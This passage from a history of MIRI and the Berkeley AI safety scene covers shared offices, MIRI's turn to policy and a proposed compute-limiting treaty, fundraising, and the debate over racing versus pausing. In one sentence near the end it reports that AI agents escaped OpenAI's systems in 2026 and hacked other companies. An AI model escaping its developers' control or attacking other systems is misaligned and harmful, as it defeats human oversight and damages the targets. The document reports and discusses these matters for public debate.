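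Other objections concerned Berkeley itself. Habryka feared that the offices had strengthened a social hierarchy, and regretted giving in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. Habryka also thought effective altruists had recruited so aggressively that they had displaced much of the local rationalist community. In October 2022 Habryka had written that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in the current social environment, and that many said they did better after leaving Berkeley or keeping their distance from the core of the community. MIRI's researchers had said much the same about their rural houses in 2020. Habryka admitted not knowing whether the evidence supported these reports.

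Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, gave more practical reasons. Managing a space well meant being there for at least a fifth of the working week, and the team already had a second site to look after. It was also hard to experiment with an office, because its managers had mostly promised to provide a basic resource and not interfere. Pace saw few new projects come out of the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. That is some evidence against the claim that a shared space produces collaboration, though it was only one organiser's impression.

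Users were apparently more positive. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other people, learned of benefits the team hadn't known about, and became more hopeful about building something similar.

### Constellation and Lighthaven

MIRI had a more direct part in another workspace. In a footnote to its account of 2021 and 2022, it wrote that it had helped set up a co-working space for other organisations working on AI risk, such as Redwood Research, an applied alignment research group. MIRI didn't name the space, but it was almost certainly Constellation, in downtown Berkeley. In a job advertisement from spring 2022, Redwood Research (2022) described Constellation as a shared office it had created and ran, and listed MIRI among the organisations whose people often worked there. Redwood's chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had earlier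 helped MIRI with recruiting. MIRI did not explain how it helped set up the space, so it's unclear how much credit it deserves.

Constellation grew quickly. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant for the office, which people from roughly 20 organisations were using, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation* (2023). A later Constellation job advertisement, *Site Operations Lead*, described four floors of an office building. By June 2026 it was hosting more than 200 people a week, according to another, *Program Coordinator (UX)*. These are the organisation's own figures, but they describe a much larger operation than the single floor MIRI and CFAR had shared on Addison Street.

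The space was once a Redwood project, but an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute, now runs it as a research centre under an interim chief executive. Besides providing desks, the institute runs fellowships, helps founders start new safety organisations and arranges briefings for senior decision-makers. Access is still limited to selected individuals and teams, who can come for short visits or longer stays.

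Lighthaven, Lightcone Infrastructure's later venue, replaced the Lightcone Offices more as a social space than as a daily workplace. Lightcone had originally planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley property that it spent part of 2023 repairing and turning into a campus. When the offices closed, Pace wanted something like a continuous festival of workshops, retreats and events, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven turned out much like that. A team member later said that customers booked it for conferences and residencies and hardly ever as office space. Over one year, only 11 of 52 weekends had no booking. People who needed a regular desk could apply to Constellation or to FAR Labs, a downtown co-working space run by a former resident of the Lightcone Offices.

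Lighthaven hosts many events, but its finances are not secure. In 2025 the campus, which covers about 30,000 square feet, earned about $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest. That December, Lightcone Infrastructure warned that it would probably shut down and begin selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed donations of $1,457,155, just above that amount. The venue was still open that September, when *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) gave an unflattering account of an event there. In November, Lightcone Commons, a new platform for donors, still listed Lighthaven among its makers' projects.

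Berkeley has therefore kept its hub, and the people who run it now defend the location much as mingyuan did. Constellation argues that organisations close to one another find staff and funders more easily, and pick up knowledge that people rarely write down. Constellation offers space in Berkeley, so it has an interest in saying this. Austin, the founder of Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, was less convinced. In *Fundraising for Mox*, Austin describes asking leaders at Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy why all the AI safety hubs were in Berkeley when so much important AI work happened across the bay. None of them had a good answer, but they agreed that a San Francisco hub made sense and hoped that somebody else would start one.

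## The turn to public communication and policy since 2023

MIRI changed its priorities while other organisations took over housing Berkeley's AI safety researchers. In early 2024 it announced that it had moved policy and public communication ahead of research during the previous year. Muehlhauser had previously cut outreach in 2013 to make room for mathematics, and in 2018 Soares had been content to leave it to other groups.

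MIRI's hope of a technical solution had been falling since its private research programme failed. As Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky published a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, then impressed some of MIRI's staff more than expected, and made it seem more plausible that world-destroying AI would need few or no new algorithmic ideas. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how long it would take for artificial general intelligence to arrive. The median answer was nine years, although one researcher said 52.

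Meanwhile, AI risk was getting public attention. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Malo Bourgon of MIRI attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. Page views and a senator's question are evidence of attention more than agreement. MIRI thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

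### Three objectives and a dissent

MIRI had three objectives, in policy, communication and research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood the subject far better and could keep such systems away from reckless people. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Its communication work was meant to support the policy work by making it normal to discuss extinction openly. MIRI also continued its research, from which it expected less.

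MIRI's leadership changed at the same time. In October 2023 it announced that Bourgon, until then its chief operating officer, had become chief executive. Soares is now president. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summed up the strategy as an attempt to "hit the brakes" long enough to find a realistic way forward.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, published a dissent in a footnote to the strategy. Thiergart accepted that a push on communication and policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's advantage over other groups lay in research. Thiergart argued that scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally grounded in experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. Thiergart also expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three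 years. MIRI has since done some of what Thiergart asked for, because much of its policy work is technical research on how regulation could function. But MIRI addresses that research mainly to governments, with the aim of securing a halt.

### Designing a halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team does this research. By mid-2024 it was commenting on draft US guidance for managing AI risk and on a framework from four senators. The team's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The team concluded that the only one that avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe was for countries to build the off switch together and then probably use it for a long time.

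MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, released in November 2025, describes how such an agreement could work. Training an advanced model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the agreement would cap that number. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, they would track the specialised chips that do the arithmetic and check what each was being used for. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

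In the version released the following July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) judged the scheme technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately. They conceded that better AI or new ways of building it could weaken the scheme, and that countries do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Delay makes the technical problem worse, because a cap on computation restrains people less as their methods become more efficient.

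The team also trains newcomers. *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI* announced a research fellowship for 2026, with a target of 5 to 20 people depending on the strength of the applicants. MIRI was willing to run several small cohorts and to set dates to suit a single good candidate. The fellowship is a distant successor to the summer programmes that once fed MIRI's mathematical research.

### The book, the politicians and AI StopWatch

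In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They think this is still avoidable because nobody has built one yet and governments can stop attempts to do so.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers were an unusually varied group, including the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Some endorsers did not accept the thesis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote for the book's website that he was skeptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than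 the book earned.

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that its talks with policymakers had become more productive than a year before, and that several members of Congress had credited the book with a valuable effect on their thinking. These conversations were private, and this is MIRI's own account of them. There are also some public signs of interest. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026. According to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, from March 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on superintelligence. On 30 April, Sanders hosted an online forum on the "existential threat" of AI and complained that Congress had held no serious discussion of it, though he may have been moving toward this position before the briefing.

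A committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify, and members of the governance team took part in the working groups for a European Union code of practice on AI.

In 2026 MIRI also launched AI StopWatch, a news channel whose writers post every day, with a daily digest and a podcast. The channel covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would be more willing to hear its views on the long-term danger. This approach is softer than the one MIRI described two years earlier, when it wrote that it wanted "to shatter" the range of acceptable opinion rather than shift it.

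### Who pays for it

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve. It wanted to raise another $6 million so that its reserves would cover two years of spending.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, and MIRI called it the largest in its history. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about $1.8 million came from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match donations up to that amount. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the donated money. Nearly a third of the donations arrived on the last day.

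In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a prospective donor brought up the secrecy of 2018 and asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced and spent over several years. The donor wrote that withholding most of the work might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money, but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to cover the rest of MIRI's fundraising goal, and soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. The two gifts made up almost four fifths of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in those months, so it still depends on a few wealthy people, even though it now addresses the general public.

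### The end of the agent foundations team

In June 2024, Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left MIRI, which was the clearest effect of the turn on the local research community. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected its kind of mathematics to produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but the leadership decided on a complete separation.

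MIRI wrote that the members would continue as independent researchers. Someone who was helping them find a new legal home commented that the most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers, which would probably suit most of them, but that the team had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda. The same person had drafted an open letter against the separation, but decided after talking to the team that it would be better off outside an organisation with so little hope in its work. These statements do not establish whether the researchers stayed in Berkeley, but MIRI no longer had a team working on the subject that had brought in many of its early recruits.

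Other readers were less happy. One asked how Garrabrant and Demski were "going to eat", and why an organisation that wanted a pause would not support the research needed during it. A MIRI employee answered that it still sponsored some alignment work and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this kind. MIRI gave a further reason in its 2023 strategy. Soares and Yudkowsky did not think people should be attempting technical alignment at their present level of ability, and would prefer to make humans smarter first and leave the problem to those smarter humans. Another reader wondered what would have happened if MIRI had never sold the Singularity Summit, which might by then have been a powerful platform for advocacy.

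MIRI once flew programmers and mathematicians to Bodega Bay, but it now looks for people to work on communications and governance. When it outlined its hiring plans at the end of 2025, the communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI wanted someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses, someone to measure which arguments worked, and someone to manage relations with allies and journalists. For governance, it sought people with policy experience, writers who could make technical ideas accessible, and capable researchers. Little of the 2026 budget was for programmers or mathematicians. It set aside about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of the governance work.

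MIRI did not say where any of these roles would be based, but promised fuller announcements later. It had already relaxed its old Berkeley requirement in 2021, so the turn to policy does not fully explain why these roles had no such requirement.

### Should anyone who fears superintelligence help to build it?

MIRI's call for a halt puts it at odds with people who share much of its fear but work at AI companies, many of them across the bay in San Francisco. People still move between the two camps, and in 2025 MIRI hired an operations employee who had come from Anthropic.

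In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends working at such companies. He distinguishes two strategies. Plan A, which he prefers, is a global pause, and Plan C is for a world where the race continues. In his example of Plan C, a company that takes alignment seriously is six months ahead of its less careful rivals. It stops just short of superintelligence, spends the six months on alignment research with the help of its very advanced AIs, and releases a system at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if governments fail to act.

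The plan needs careful companies with strong alignment teams to be in the lead. Alexander therefore objects to the demand that safety-minded companies, employees and countries stop regardless of what their rivals do, which he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". If they all stopped, they would give up the fallback for what Alexander thinks is at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

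Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause may well fail and that many futures where humanity survives involve Plan C. But he expects reasonable forms of quitting and speaking out to help even then, though he admits the effect is uncertain. Plan C also depends on the size of the lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use, but grants that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy and that it has probably improved its competitors' safety practices.

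MIRI also doubts that six months would be enough, because it thinks most alignment research avoids the central difficulties. If the book's thesis is right, it makes no difference how conscientious the winner of the race is. The dispute is therefore largely about whether alignment is feasible under the pressure of a race, and MIRI's critics have a serious point about timing. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's general explanation of its views, argued that MIRI's confidence depended on AI passing very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If researchers had three years with systems near the human level, it would be much harder to judge whether AI would take over. Alexander's plan would have to succeed during those same years.

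Some critics reject the case for doom altogether. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, treat the book as the closest thing to a standard statement of that case and call it unfalsifiable. That is a fair criticism of the book's central prediction, because nobody would be alive to confirm it. But some of the smaller steps towards that outcome can be observed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien point to the summer of 2026, when AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies. Those incidents show agents doing what their developers didn't want, but they don't establish whether more capable agents would kill everyone.

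A halt could also fail to achieve its purpose. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 newsletter, a critic argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate of discovery, so a year's delay is worth little if nobody makes progress on alignment during it. The critic also warned that other countries would recruit American researchers after a US ban. MIRI's answer to the danger from abroad is that the halt must be international and that countries must be able to check on one another. In 2026 it compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in favour of cooperation on AI. These statements make an agreement look less far-fetched, but a government can express willingness without committing to anything, and MIRI's own draft agreement assumes that the parties won't trust each other.

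*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes one intermediate position, in which a leading company stops its work on more capable AI, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. This would preserve most of the fallback that Alexander wants to protect. In March 2026, marchers in San Francisco made an even more cautious proposal, asking the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major lab did the same. MIRI publicised a second march there in July.

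By then the companies had moved some way towards MIRI. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, and MIRI urged its readers to use the moment to press their political representatives for a halt. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. In a post in early December, MIRI cited the resignation and the employees' letter as signs that a global conversation had begun. MIRI still wants much more than the option of a temporary pause, because it seeks a halt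 that lasts until people understand what they are building.

People in the community disagree about which view prevails among them. Alexander believes that opinion has swung too far against the fallback, and that newer members take it for an accelerationist plot. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, one of the groups once based at the Lightcone Offices, has the opposite impression. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she describes a local view that it is sophisticated to worry about over-regulating AI, though she thinks regulating too little would be much worse. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) says he thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one, and that Alexander's plan amounts to the good guys racing ahead of the bad guys. Ben Pace, formerly of the Lightcone Offices, joined the debate on 3 December with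 *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). He feels "deep distaste" for Alexander's position but worries about how many people are attacking it, because he thinks the strongest case should win rather than the loudest.
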